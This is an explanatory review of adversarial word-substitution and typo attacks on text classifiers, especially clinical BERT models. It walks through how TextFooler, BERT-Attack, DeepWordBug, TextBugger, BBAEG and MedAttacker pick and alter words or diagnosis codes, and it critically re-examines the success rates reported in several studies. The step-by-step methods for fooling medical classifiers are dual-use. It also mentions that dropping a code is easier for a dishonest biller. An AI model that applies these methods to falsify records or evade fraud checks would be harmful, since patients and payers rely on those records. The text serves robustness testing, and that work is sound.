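Trying every possible edit to a note would take too long. If each word in a 100-word note has 50 possible substitutes, there are 5,000 ways to change one word and more than 12 million ways to change two. The best-known attacks on text shorten the search in much the same way:

1. Rank the words by their influence on the prediction.
2. Generate replacements for the most influential word.
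3. Discard replacements that fail a check on meaning or grammar.
4. Submit the note to the model with each remaining replacement.
5. Stop if one of them changes the label. Otherwise keep the replacement that lowered the true label's score most, and go back to step 2 with the next word.

Suppose a classifier flags notes that mention an adverse drug event when it gives them a probability above 0.5. It gives "The patient developed a rash after starting amoxicillin" a probability of 0.90. The attacker deletes each word in turn. The probability falls to 0.60 without "rash", 0.75 without "developed" and 0.80 without "amoxicillin", so the attacker replaces "rash" first. The attacker finds "eruption", "exanthem" and "itch" in a thesaurus, but "itch" fails the meaning check. "Eruption" lowers the probability to 0.70 and "exanthem" to 0.62. Neither changes the label, so the attacker keeps "exanthem"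 and moves on to "developed". Replacing that with "manifested" lowers the probability to 0.46, and the classifier no longer flags the note. The edited sentence contains the grammatical error "a exanthem" because the attack changed the noun but not the article.

This search is greedy, meaning that it keeps the best edit at each step and never goes back. A different pair of edits might have worked, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the record is safe. The search also ranks edits by small drops in confidence scores, which a server hides if it returns only labels, although Guo and colleagues' attack worked with labels alone.

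### Replacing whole words: TextFooler and BERT-Attack

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which scores each word w in a text X by deleting it:

influence(w) = F(X) − F(X without w)

where F is the model's confidence in the true label. If the deletion alone changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the wrong label's confidence. To protect the grammar, it then drops very common words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking. The list of common words includes "none", so the attack leaves that negation alone. "Denies", which does the same job in many clinical notes, has no such protection.

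For each remaining word, TextFooler looks up the 50 nearest words in the attacker's table of word vectors, which is designed for finding synonyms and is separate from the classifier's embedding table. A candidate must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original word and be the same part of speech. TextFooler then uses another model to compare the altered text with the original, and discards the candidate if the two are not similar enough. If several candidates change the label, it picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original.

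This attack cut a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 90.9 to 13.6 per cent by changing 6.1 per cent of the words. It needed an average of 1,134 queries for reviews of about 215 words, and 4,403 for news articles of about 885 words. Discharge summaries can be even longer, so a cap on queries would hinder the attack more on them than on film reviews.

Testers can also run TextFooler from *TextAttack* (2020), a software library of published attacks. The library's version accepts replacement words with a similarity as low as 0.5 and lets nouns and verbs replace each other. This looser filter leaves more candidates, so the library's success rates are not directly comparable with those in the original paper.

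A fixed table of synonyms ignores context, so it lists the same replacements for "discharge" whether a patient is leaving hospital or a wound is leaking. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead takes replacements from a second copy of BERT, which learned in pretraining to fill in hidden words. To rank the words in a text, the attack swaps each one for BERT's "hidden word" marker and measures how far the classifier's score for the true label drops. To find replacements, it feeds BERT the whole sentence with nothing hidden and takes the K most probable words at each position. The original word stays visible because, if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. Similarly, if a drug name were hidden, almost any other drug would fit.

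BERT can suggest a word's antonym as a replacement, so BERT-Attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms in sentiment tasks. Anyone testing a clinical model would need a similar list for pairs such as "hypertension" and "hypotension". Long medical terms are also difficult because the attack has to combine suggestions for every piece the tokeniser splits them into. If a drug name has t pieces and BERT makes K suggestions for each, there are K^t combinations, so ten suggestions for each of four pieces make 10,000. BERT-Attack ranks the combinations by the probability BERT assigns them, but the top-ranked one may not be a real drug name.

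On the same film reviews, BERT-Attack cut accuracy to 11.4 per cent with 454 queries, while TextFooler cut it to 13.6 per cent with 1,134. The difference was larger on the long news articles, where BERT-Attack changed 1.1 per cent of the words, or about ten per article, and TextFooler changed 11.7 per cent.

### Misspelling words: DeepWordBug and TextBugger

DeepWordBug misspells important words and so needs no synonyms. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, gave it four ways to score the word at position i:

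- Replace-1: F(X) − F(X with word i replaced by an "unknown" token)
- Head: F(words 1 to i) − F(words 1 to i−1)
- Tail: F(words i to n) − F(words i+1 to n)
- Combined: head + λ × tail, where λ sets the weight of the tail

In the amoxicillin example, the head score of "rash" is the model's confidence on "The patient developed a rash" minus its confidence on "The patient developed a". A recurrent network processes text from left to right, so it gives every head score in one pass. With BERT, an attacker must submit each shortened text separately.

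DeepWordBug then swaps, substitutes, deletes or inserts a letter in the top-ranked words, turning "Artist" into "Artsit", "Arxist", "Artst" or "Articst", for example. Gao and colleagues designed this attack for models with a fixed dictionary, where one wrong letter turns a word into "unknown" and replaces its vector with an unrelated one. Accuracy fell by an average of 68 per cent for a word-level recurrent network and 48 per cent for a character-level convolutional network. Neither network is a transformer, and BERT's tokeniser breaks a misspelt word into pieces instead of discarding it, so these figures don't apply to BERT.

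*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) combines typos with word swaps. The attack tries five changes to each chosen word: inserting a space ("foolish" becomes "f oolish"), deleting a letter ("folish"), swapping two letters ("fooilsh"), replacing a letter with a lookalike or a neighbouring key ("fo0lish"), and replacing the word with one of the five nearest words in a vector table ("silly"). It keeps the version that lowers the model's confidence most, and ends in failure if the text becomes too different from the original.

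TextBugger ranks words by gradient when it has access to the model's weights. Without that access, it submits each sentence alone, discards those that don't produce the document's label, and ranks the words in the remaining sentences by how much deleting each one changes the model's score. This suits reviews, where one sentence often states the whole opinion. But a diagnosis may depend on a symptom in one sentence and a laboratory result in another, and TextBugger discards both sentences if neither produces the label alone.

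### Swapping medical names: BBAEG

Many medical names run to several words, and an attack that edits one word at a time may turn "colorectal adenoma" into a phrase that names nothing. Mondal (2021), in *BBAEG*, therefore replaced whole names at once. BBAEG runs a program that finds drugs and diseases in the text and links them to DrugBank, a drug database, or MeSH, a standard medical vocabulary, to obtain synonyms. It ranks words by deletion, as TextFooler does, and then tries three kinds of edit in order:

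1. Replace a medical name with a listed synonym, or any other word with one of BERT's ten best suggestions.
2. Rearrange two letters, or add stray characters at the start or end of the word.
3. Write out a number in words.

Mondal illustrates these edits with a sentence about a patient who developed rhabdomyolysis (muscle breakdown) while taking clozapine for schizophrenia. The first kind of edit produced "Clozapinum" and "dementia Praecox", the second "clpazoine" and "schizoerhpnia", and the third "twenty-one-year-old". Dementia praecox is a former name for schizophrenia, but a ward note today is unlikely to use it. A medical vocabulary therefore helps an attacker find terms that refer to the same thing, but doesn't ensure that they are plausible in a clinical record.

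| Attack | How it ranks words | Replacements | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Deletes each word | 50 nearest synonyms | Word and sentence similarity, part of speech |
| BERT-Attack | Hides each word | BERT's suggestions in context | Sentence similarity; antonyms in sentiment tasks |
| DeepWordBug | Substitutes "unknown" or compares partial texts | Four kinds of typo | Few changed letters |
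| TextBugger | Uses gradients, or deletes words in key sentences | Four kinds of typo, five nearest words | Sentence similarity |
| BBAEG | Deletes each word | Medical synonyms, BERT's suggestions, typos, written-out numbers | Sentence similarity, part of speech |

Mondal tested BBAEG on two datasets that label text by whether it mentions an adverse drug event. One contains tweets, and the other, the ADE corpus, contains sentences from medical case reports. On the tweets, BioBERT's accuracy fell from 86 to 37 per cent and ClinicalBERT's from 81 to 46. On the ADE corpus, BioBERT's fell from 87 to 45 per cent and ClinicalBERT's from 81 to 50. Two biomedical experts still gave the correct label to at least 90 per cent of a sample of the altered texts.

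BBAEG's advantage over TextFooler varied widely. On the tweets, BioBERT's accuracy was 51 per cent under TextFooler, 14 points higher than under BBAEG. ClinicalBERT's accuracy was 47 per cent under TextFooler, only one point different from its accuracy under BBAEG. The larger gap cannot be attributed to medical synonyms alone, because BBAEG also uses typos. When Mondal tested the edits separately, synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 35 points and rearranged letters by 38.

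### Why typos did more damage than synonyms

Moradi and Samwald fine-tuned BioBERT, SciBERT, BioMed-RoBERTa and Bio-ClinicalBERT on five tasks each and attacked them with HotFlip, DeepWordBug, TextBugger and TextFooler. For word swaps in TextBugger and TextFooler, they chose replacements close to the original word in word vectors trained on biomedical papers. Scores fell by an average of 21.0 points under character edits and 18.9 under word edits.

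These averages mix accuracy, F1 scores and correlations, so they are only a rough summary. Two of the five tasks, MedNLI and MedSTS, used clinical text. In MedNLI, the model judges whether one statement about a patient follows from another, and in MedSTS it rates the similarity of sentences from Mayo Clinic records. The other three tasks used abstracts of published research. Scores fell most, by 25.2 points under character edits and 22.8 under word edits, on the task of labelling sentences in abstracts as background, methods, results and so on. Moradi and Samwald suggest that simpler tasks are easier to attack.

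Moradi and Samwald blame unfamiliar word pieces, like those from "plaecbo", for the extra damage from typos. A synonym is usually a word that the model has seen many times. The choice of attacks doesn't explain the gap, since HotFlip and TextBugger, which they ran with both kinds of edit, also did about two points more damage on average when they edited characters than when they edited words. Another possible reason is that HotFlip checks similarity and part of speech only when it swaps whole words. Those checks rule out some of the most damaging swaps but no typos. A tester could separate the two explanations by comparing typos that leave familiar word pieces with typos that don't.

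The checks on word swaps were not strict enough to prevent every change of meaning. For example, one successful edit changed "acute" to "severe" in a description of a heart attack.

Access to the model's gradients helped the attacker surprisingly little. Moradi and Samwald concluded that white-box attacks generally did more harm, but results were mixed for TextBugger, the only attack they ran in both settings. Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and task, replacing words lowered performance by 19.8 points in the white-box version and 18.3 in the black-box version, while misspelling them lowered it by 20.3 and 21.8 points respectively. Keeping the weights secret would therefore have given these models little protection, as long as the attacker could see their confidence scores.

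The choice of base model mattered little too. Under character edits, the average fall ranged from 20.5 points for Bio-ClinicalBERT to 21.6 for BioMed-RoBERTa. Moradi and Samwald attribute Bio-ClinicalBERT's relatively good results on the two clinical tasks to its training on clinical notes. Mondal argues almost the opposite, that BioBERT and SciBERT were more sensitive because their training had covered the vocabulary of the test data. Neither experiment varied the training text while holding the rest of the model constant. RoBERTa, a general model, was the hardest to fool in Mondal's tests, but its biomedical version lost as much as the other models in Moradi and Samwald's. These results give a developer no good reason to pick one of these models for its robustness.

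### Typos in full discharge summaries

Most of the texts in these experiments were a sentence or two long. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment*, Raja and Tuwani (2020) attacked whole discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, which averaged about 1,400 tokens. The model assigned the 50 most frequent codes from ICD-9, the predecessor of ICD-10. Raja and Tuwani measured top-5 precision, the share of the model's five highest-ranked codes that were correct.

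One attack used gradients to choose each word, generated every possible typo for it, and kept the most damaging one. With 30 words changed, less than 3 per cent of a typical summary, precision fell from 0.62 to 0.377. With randomly chosen words, but still the worst typo for each, it fell only to 0.567. Using gradients to choose the words therefore accounted for nearly four fifths of the damage. In one summary, ten typos, including "tacheostomy" for "tracheostomy", pushed respiratory ventilation out of the top five codes.

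The figures probably understate what this attack could do, because on some summaries the edits raised precision and the program kept them anyway. But the target was a convolutional network that treated any word seen fewer than three times in training as "unknown", so one wrong letter could make it lose a word completely. Raja and Tuwani expected typos to also harm models that read word pieces, and Moradi and Samwald's results support this for short texts. To find out whether it holds for full-length summaries, a tester would have to repeat the experiment on a transformer.

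### A high success rate on doubtful data

Maulana, Basuki and Wardhana (2025) found a much larger effect in *Exploiting vulnerabilities of machine learning models in medical text*, where they ran the *TextAttack* version of TextFooler on 1,000 descriptions of lung conditions in eight categories. Their abstract gives a success rate of 76.8 per cent against BERT. Their detailed results give 85.40 per cent for MedBERT, the model they used, which matches the reported fall in accuracy from 99.97 to 14.60 per cent. A stack of traditional classifiers lost only about five points.

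The accuracy before the attack is suspiciously high. The abstract gives 99.98 per cent for all three kinds of model, including simple ones, even though the data are patients' loose descriptions of overlapping symptoms. Maulana and colleagues call such figures unrealistic and name overfitting and data leakage (information from the test data getting into training) as possible causes.

The texts show signs of leakage between training and test data. Many contain stray words that no patient would use, such as "I don't have any hydrotasimeter snakish chest pains", and look like automatic variations on a smaller set of descriptions. The four errors that Maulana and colleagues print all repeat "i can't breathe" with different odd words mixed in, yet two have one label and two have another. If near-copies ended up in both the training and test data, a model could score almost 100 per cent by memorising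 phrases, and TextFooler would then succeed by altering those phrases. The 85 per cent figure may therefore largely reflect this dataset and be a poor guide to how a classifier trained on varied notes would perform under attack.

Some of the successes are doubtful. In one, TextFooler replaced "mucus" with "pus", and the prediction changed from obstructive to infectious lung disease. Coughing up pus suggests an infection, so the new label may fit the edited text better.

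Maulana and colleagues also replaced TextFooler's synonym table with suggestions from BERT, which more than halved the attack's success rate, to 35.53 per cent. Li, Ma and colleagues had got better results with BERT's suggestions than with synonyms, but their attack was designed around those suggestions, whereas Maulana and colleagues kept the filters built for TextFooler's synonyms.

The same named attack therefore gave very different results in different hands:

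| Study | Text | Target | Score before (%) | Score after TextFooler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Film reviews | BERT | 90.9 | 13.6 |
| Moradi and Samwald | Treatments and diseases in abstracts | BioBERT | 91.3 | 73.6 |
| Mondal | Adverse events in case reports | BioBERT | 87 | 51 |
| Maulana and colleagues | Descriptions of lung conditions | MedBERT | 99.97 | 14.60 |

The texts, synonym sources and similarity checks differ. Length also matters, because a long review has more words to change than a single sentence. A tester who reports a result "under TextFooler" should publish the settings with it.

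### Edits that change the facts

*Embeddings to Diagnosis* (Vijayaraj, 2025) also edited notes, often in ways that should change the diagnosis. The study used generative models, including GPT-4o-mini and the medical model MedGemma, to make diagnoses from synthetic notes covering seven conditions. The edits hid medical terms, negated symptoms, substituted synonyms, or shifted vital signs and laboratory values by 5 to 15 per cent. For each kind of edit, Vijayaraj varied the share of relevant terms changed in a note from none to all, then repeated the test on 90 real notes from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III.

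To look beyond the final answer, Vijayaraj converted the notes into ClinicalBERT vectors and trained a simple classifier to predict the diagnosis from them. The study's main measure, the "latent diagnosis flip rate", should be the share of notes for which an edit changes this classifier's prediction, so it must be zero when there are no edits. But the reported value is 0.91 with no edits, and it falls as the edits increase. It behaves like a rate of agreement between the simple classifier and the generative model, and Vijayaraj's conclusion interprets the fall that way.

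If the figure is read as agreement, agreement on the synthetic notes dropped from 91 to 35 per cent when the edits hid every medical term. It dropped to about 71 per cent when they negated every symptom, 73 per cent when they used synonyms and 89 per cent when they altered numbers. On the real notes, agreement started at about 69 per cent and fell to 42 per cent when the edits hid every medical term or negated every symptom, but only to 60 per cent when they used synonyms.

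A change in diagnosis is appropriate when "has chest pain" becomes "no chest pain", so the synonym results are the most relevant to an attack. They suggest some instability even without an attacker, since Vijayaraj did not search for the most harmful synonyms. They are still indirect evidence about a clinical classifier, because the vectors came from ClinicalBERT rather than the models making the diagnoses, and a fall in agreement could reflect a change in either the vectors or the diagnoses.

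An attack can change a fact without changing the correct answer if the fact is irrelevant to that answer. Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to multiple-choice medical questions in *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks*. They replaced a wrong option with another drug or disease name, which leaves the correct answer the same as long as the new option is also wrong. They then checked whether the model stopped choosing the correct answer.

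A vocabulary of drugs offers more than a thousand candidates for a single position, far more than the synonyms of any ordinary word. Xian and colleagues sampled from these instead of ranking them, and gave name j the probability

p(j) = h(j)^n / Σ h^n

where h(j) is the distance in an embedding space between that name and the correct answer, and the sum runs over all candidates. A positive n favours distant names and a negative n favours close ones. The method needs no gradients or confidence scores, only the model's chosen answer.

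The idea suggests a useful test for some classifiers, even though a note has no wrong options to replace. A model that flags adverse drug events should give "developed a rash after starting amoxicillin" the same label whichever drug is named, so a tester can swap in other drugs without having to argue that they are synonyms.

### Attacks on records made of codes

Some risk models take a patient's history as a series of visits, each with a few diagnosis codes, rather than as prose. Codes have no equivalent of a misspelling, because a mistyped code is either invalid or a different diagnosis.

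Ye, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *MedAttacker*, adapted the black-box procedure to this structure. Their attack first scores each visit by how much it adds to the visits before it:

contribution(t) = F(visits 1 to t) − F(visits 1 to t−1)

MedAttacker scores visits with DeepWordBug's head score. Within each visit, it scores each code by deleting it, as TextFooler does with words. It then turns both sets of scores into probabilities and uses them to sample a visit, then a code within it. For the chosen code, it tries up to ten substitutes from the same diagnostic category and keeps the one that changes the model's output most.

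MedAttacker makes up to five such edits in one attempt, then starts again from the original record. Each time, it becomes more likely to choose positions where an edit had a large effect. This form of reinforcement learning lets the attack recover from choices that would leave a greedy search stuck. It also takes many queries, up to 50 per attempt if it tries ten substitutes for each of five edits.

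Ye and colleagues tested three models on insurance claims, predicting heart failure, kidney disease or dementia. The patients had around 40 visits each, and MedAttacker could edit 20 of those visits. The table gives its success rates as percentages.

| Target | Type | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiTANet | Time-aware attention network | 23.05 | 21.89 | 26.83 |
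| Retain | Recurrent network | 8.98 | 8.84 | 14.68 |
| SAnD | Transformer | 3.46 | 12.93 | 4.40 |

Ye and colleagues divided the number of successful attacks by the number of records in the whole test set, including those the model already got wrong. Their rates therefore equal the fall in accuracy in percentage points. If HiTANet had started with 80 per cent accuracy on heart failure, a rate of 23 per cent would mean that the attack overturned about 29 per cent of its correct predictions.

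Ye and colleagues recommend transformers because SAnD, the only target they identify as one, had low attack success rates for heart failure and dementia. They suggest that recurrent networks accumulate errors as they work through a sequence, while a transformer processes the visits in parallel. But SAnD was easier to fool than Retain on the kidney dataset, and HiTANet, which is also built on attention, was the easiest target on all three datasets. Results from one transformer on three datasets are too little evidence for a general recommendation.

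MedAttacker easily beat random substitution, which succeeded in only about 1 per cent of cases on average. Its lead over PWWS, an existing attack designed for text, was much smaller. Averaged over the three models, the lead was 1.3 percentage points for heart failure and less than half a point for each of the other diseases. Against SAnD, PWWS did better on kidney disease and dementia. When testing a transformer that reads codes, it is therefore worth also running an adapted text attack. Allowing more edits also helps the attacker. With 15 edits instead of five, MedAttacker's success rate against HiTANet on heart failure rose from 23.05 to 30.52 per cent.

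MedAttacker lowered HiTANet's predicted risk of heart failure from 0.70 to 0.33 by replacing three codes in one record. It changed alcohol abuse to alcohol dependence in remission, lumbago to a neck condition, and chronic airway obstruction to a form of chronic bronchitis. Finlayson and colleagues had imagined edits to back pain and alcohol abuse in their opioid example, and here edits to similar diagnoses helped fool an actual model. Ye and colleagues say the altered record still looks reasonable, but the attack changed the alcohol code in only one visit. The next two visits still list alcohol abuse, so a reviewer who compared the visits might notice the apparent relapse.

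MedAttacker replaces codes only with others from the same category, so it does not test the omission of a true code, as in the metabolic syndrome example. Omission is easier for a dishonest biller, who does not have to find a plausible replacement, and it adds no code that could contradict the rest of the record. A tester can include omissions by adding "no code" to every list of substitutes.

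## Judging a reported attack success rate

One test of an attack can yield several percentages, depending on what the tester counts and what she divides by. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test records correctly, and an attack turns 450 of those 900 predictions wrong. That gives three figures:

- attack success rate: 450 ÷ 900 = 50 per cent
- after-attack accuracy: 450 ÷ 1,000 = 45 per cent
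- drop in accuracy: 90 − 45 = 45 percentage points

The success rate excludes the 100 records that the classifier got wrong before the attack, because they had no correct prediction to overturn. If A is the accuracy before the attack and S is the success rate, the accuracy after the attack is A × (1 − S) and the drop is A × S. Readers can use these formulas to calculate a missing figure. Mondal, for example, reported no success rates, but BioBERT's accuracy on case reports fell from 87 to 45 per cent, which implies a success rate of 42 ÷ 87, or about 48 per cent.

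Some studies calculate "attack success rate" differently. Ye and colleagues divided by the whole test set, which would give 45 per cent here. Curl and colleagues counted every image that a model misclassified after the attack, including any it had got wrong beforehand, which would give 55 per cent. The choice matters more when the classifier is less accurate. Curl and colleagues' models had not been trained on the medical images, so many predictions were probably wrong from the start. A model that guessed at random among the nine tissue types in one of their datasets would have a "success rate" of 89 per cent without any attack.

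This definition may also explain one of Curl and colleagues' main findings, that the success rate hardly varied with the size of the change to the image. An image that the model misclassified before the attack is likely to count as a success at every size of change. They rightly concluded that a success rate alone is an inadequate measure of robustness, but the lack of correlation is weak evidence for that conclusion.

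None of these figures measures whether the altered records still mean the same thing. Suppose reviewers read the 450 altered records and find that the edits changed the meaning of 180 (40 per cent). The other 270 are valid successes, so the valid success rate is 270 ÷ 900, or 30 per cent. This is a minimum, because most attacks stop at the first edit that changes the classifier's prediction. If the search had rejected the 180 bad edits, it might have found acceptable ones for some of those records.

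### A clinical study whose figures conflict

Soberano and Condes (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Healthcare*, reported some of the few results for FGSM, PGD and JSMA on a clinical text transformer. They list a dataset of 8,000 anonymised notes and success rates of 16 per cent for FGSM, 21 per cent for PGD and 28 per cent for JSMA. Elsewhere they write that the transformer's accuracy fell by nearly 30 per cent under FGSM and PGD.

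These statements are hard to reconcile. The drop in percentage points is A × S, and A cannot exceed 1, so with a success rate of 16 per cent, the drop can be at most 16 points. The other two definitions above give the same limit, and only the JSMA figure is close to 30.

The results reported for their other models have similar problems. For a model that reads heart tracings (ECGs), PGD's success rate is 42 per cent in the text but 26 per cent in the table, where 42 per cent is the PGD result for the image model. JSMA lowered the image model's accuracy from 92 to 40 per cent, a drop of 52 points, and the table lists a success rate of 52 per cent. The success rate would be 57 per cent as a share of originally correct predictions. The "success rates" in the table may therefore be drops in accuracy.

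Soberano and Condes do not identify the transformer or explain how they applied the three attacks to text. Their formulas add small amounts to the input numbers, which suggests the attacks changed token vectors. But they give no value for ε and do not describe turning the altered vectors back into words, so a reader can't tell whether anyone could produce the same changes by editing a note.

The paper's discussion of limitations describes the study as based mainly on theoretical models and "simulated success rates" instead of real-world patient data. This seems inconsistent with the study's 8,000 notes. It also weakens the statistical evidence, which includes five trials per attack, narrow confidence intervals and p-values below 0.01. If the success rates came from a simulation, a small p-value is evidence only about the simulation, not about how a classifier handles notes.

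The study also compares four defences. Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to the training data, gradient masking hides the gradients from the attacker, randomised smoothing averages predictions over noisy copies of the input, and Lipschitz constraints limit how fast the output can change as the input changes. The last column below is recalculated, and the other figures are from the study, in per cent or percentage points.

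| Defence | Before attack | Under attack | After defence | Reported gain | Gain over attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 75 | 62 | 89 | 14 | 27 |
| Gradient masking | 78 | 65 | 85 | 7 | 20 |
| Randomised smoothing | 73 | 59 | 88 | 15 | 29 |
| Lipschitz constraints | 80 | 68 | 90 | 10 | 22 |

Soberano and Condes measured each gain from the accuracy before the attack. For adversarial training, they report a gain of 14 points, from 75 to 89 per cent. A defence against attacks should instead be judged against the accuracy under attack, which was 62 per cent, making the gain 27 points. But this assumes that 89 per cent is the defended model's accuracy under attack. If it is the accuracy on clean records, the table contains no evidence of robustness. All four defended models also scored 7 to 15 points higher than the undefended models did before any attack, which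 is surprising and needs an explanation.

The table pools results across model types, so no row gives results for the text transformer alone. The reported increases in training time are also pooled. Adversarial training multiplied training time by 1.5, randomised smoothing by 1.8 and Lipschitz constraints by 1.1.

Readers can accept this study's argument that hospitals should test clinical text models against attacks, and that testers should report the types of error as well as accuracy. They should not quote 16, 21 or 28 per cent as the measured vulnerability of a clinical transformer, use these figures to rank the three attacks, or expect adversarial training to add 14 points to a text classifier.

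### Did the edit change the meaning?

A clearly reported success rate can still mislead if the edits change the text's meaning. When Jin and colleagues introduced the TextFooler attack, they asked people whether 100 altered film reviews were similar to the originals. The average rating was 0.91 on a scale from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar). The average was 0.86 for 100 items from a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

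In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) objected to asking people whether two passages are similar, because passages that differ by a few words look similar even if those words reverse the meaning. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, closer to "not sure" (3) than to "agree" (4).

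Raising TextFooler's minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and adding a grammar checker, increased the average rating to about 4 ("agree"). These changes also reduced the success rate against BERT from 85–95 per cent to 5–15 per cent on five general-text datasets.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) made the stronger claim in *BERT is Robust!* that between 96 and 99 per cent of the successful examples from four attacks on BERT did not preserve meaning. The attacks were TextFooler, BERT-Attack, PWWS (which takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary database) and BAE (which takes suggestions from BERT). The texts were news articles and short customer reviews.

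For each attack, crowd workers judged 100 word swaps, each shown in a short stretch of surrounding text with the changed word highlighted. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the swap preserved the meaning, and Hauser and colleagues counted a swap as acceptable if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree"). TextFooler's swaps were acceptable 24 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for PWWS, 7 per cent for BERT-Attack and 3 per cent for BAE.

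Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted an altered text as valid only if every swap in it was acceptable. They estimated the valid share as

valid share = Σ p(i) × q^i

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that changed i words and q is the share of acceptable swaps. With q = 0.24, an attack that changes one word is valid 24 per cent of the time. For two words this falls to about 6 per cent, and for three to about 1 per cent. Averaged over the actual numbers of changed words, the result was about 4 per cent for TextFooler and 1 per cent for BAE.

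The figure of 96 to 99 per cent is extrapolated from single swaps, since the workers never judged a whole altered text. The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes the estimate generous to the attacks, partly because a reader who sees several changes is less likely to accept the whole. But texts differ in how easily their words can be replaced, which tends to make the formula underestimate the share of valid attacks. Suppose that no swap is acceptable in half of the texts and 48 per cent are acceptable in the other half. The average is still 24 per cent, but 11.5 per cent of two-word attacks are valid, twice as many as the formula predicts.

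Later work supports the criticism of individual swaps. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news articles. Only 20.2 per cent of the replacements were synonyms of the word as used in the sentence, while 75.4 per cent were synonyms of the word in some other sense. For example, WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend" in the sense of pressing somebody to act, which is not what the word means in "I highly recommend it".

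Other evidence is more favourable to the attacks. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), 378 adults labelled original and altered reviews as positive or negative. They correctly labelled 88.8 per cent of the originals and 71.9 per cent of the altered texts across nine attacks. For TextFooler, the figure was 85.9 per cent, not significantly lower than for the originals. For BAE, it was 55.4 per cent, little better than guessing.

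TextFooler can score 4 per cent in one study and 86 per cent in the other because the studies used different criteria. Hauser and colleagues required every swap to preserve meaning, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues required only that readers still choose the right label. The second test is weaker because a film review can remain obviously positive after several of its words change meaning, and a reader guessing between two labels is right half the time. Mondal's two biomedical experts also judged labels, so their agreement on at least 90 per cent of altered texts doesn't show that the clinical details were preserved.

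An edit to a clinical record can change a fact without changing the correct label. If the classifier then gives the wrong label, it has made an error, but the attacker has also falsified the record in a way that could mislead the next doctor who reads it. A report should therefore give both the share of successful attacks that preserve the correct label and the share that preserve the facts in the record.

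Even people find it hard to write valid attacks. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who swapped words in a text fooled a sentiment classifier in about half of cases. Independent readers judged that only 58 per cent of those successes kept the original sentiment, so the valid success rate was about 29 per cent.

### "Acute STEMI" and "severe STEMI"

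Moradi and Samwald give an example from MedNLI that shows why a specialist needs to check clinical edits. The first statement reported ST elevation, a pattern on an ECG, and a defect on a heart scan. The second read "The patient has an acute STEMI", which is a heart attack that produces ST elevation. BioBERT correctly answered that the second statement followed from the first. The attack changed "an acute STEMI" to "an severe STEMI", and BioBERT then answered "neutral", meaning that the second statement might or might not be true.

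Moradi and Samwald describe the replacements as synonyms that preserve the meaning. In everyday English, "acute" can mean severe, as in an acute shortage, but in medicine it means that an illness started suddenly or recently. An ECG with ST elevation supports the claim that a heart attack is happening now, but the first statement does not specify its severity. "Neutral" is therefore a defensible answer, and perhaps the correct one. The case is too doubtful to count as a clear error by the model, although a cardiologist might object that every STEMI is severe.

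The attack also changed the first statement. It replaced "exhibited" with "showed", which is harmless, and the scan's "defect" with "deficiency". It changed "ST elevation" to "ST increase", which a doctor would understand but would be unlikely to write. This edit may have mattered most, because it removed the phrase that gives a STEMI its name.

A tester could find out by restoring "acute", leaving the other edits in place and running the model again. If the model still answered "neutral", the example would be much better evidence of a weakness. As printed, the example fails both tests of validity because at least one swap changed the meaning, and the correct label may have changed with it.

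### How clinicians should review the edits

A crowd worker would probably accept "severe" as a substitute for "acute", so the reviewers need to know the specialty. For a classifier that assigns billing codes, they should include professional medical coders.

The review works best in two stages. In the first, a clinician labels a mix of altered and unaltered records, one at a time, without seeing the model's prediction. The unaltered records show how often clinicians disagree with the dataset's original labels. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants mislabelled 28.1 per cent of altered texts but also 11.2 per cent of the originals, so the errors on altered texts should not all be attributed to the attacks.

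In the second stage, the clinician compares the two versions with the changes highlighted and judges whether each change preserves the clinical meaning. Hauser and colleagues recommend highlighting because a reader given two long documents may not look for small differences. The question put to the clinician should follow Morris and colleagues and be about meaning instead of similarity.

An edit that changes the classifier's prediction may still look suspicious to a reader. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that participants identified 60.3 per cent of altered texts as computer-altered, and concluded that such attacks are impractical where people read the text. But an automated claims system may process a note that no person opens, and a rushed ward note may contain enough genuine typos to hide a few more. A report of an attack's success rate should therefore state who would read the record before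 anyone acts on the prediction.

### Query budgets and limits on the edits

An attack with unlimited queries to the model will usually do at least as well as one limited to 100. On short film reviews, however, Morris and colleagues found that the limits on the edits affected the success rate far more than the size of the search did. Under the same limits on the edits, they compared TextFooler's greedy search with a genetic algorithm, which combines many altered texts and keeps the best.

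| Limits on the edits | Search | Success rate (%) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's original limits | Greedy | 91.1 | 77 |
| TextFooler's original limits | Genetic | 95.0 | 3,226 |
| Stricter limits | Greedy | 10.6 | 27 |
| Stricter limits | Genetic | 12.0 | 4,432 |

Using the genetic algorithm multiplied the number of queries by more than 40 and raised the success rate by at most four percentage points, while loosening the limits on the attack raised it by about 80 points. A new attack with a higher success rate may therefore have a better search method or just looser limits, and the only way to tell is to compare it with earlier attacks under the same limits.

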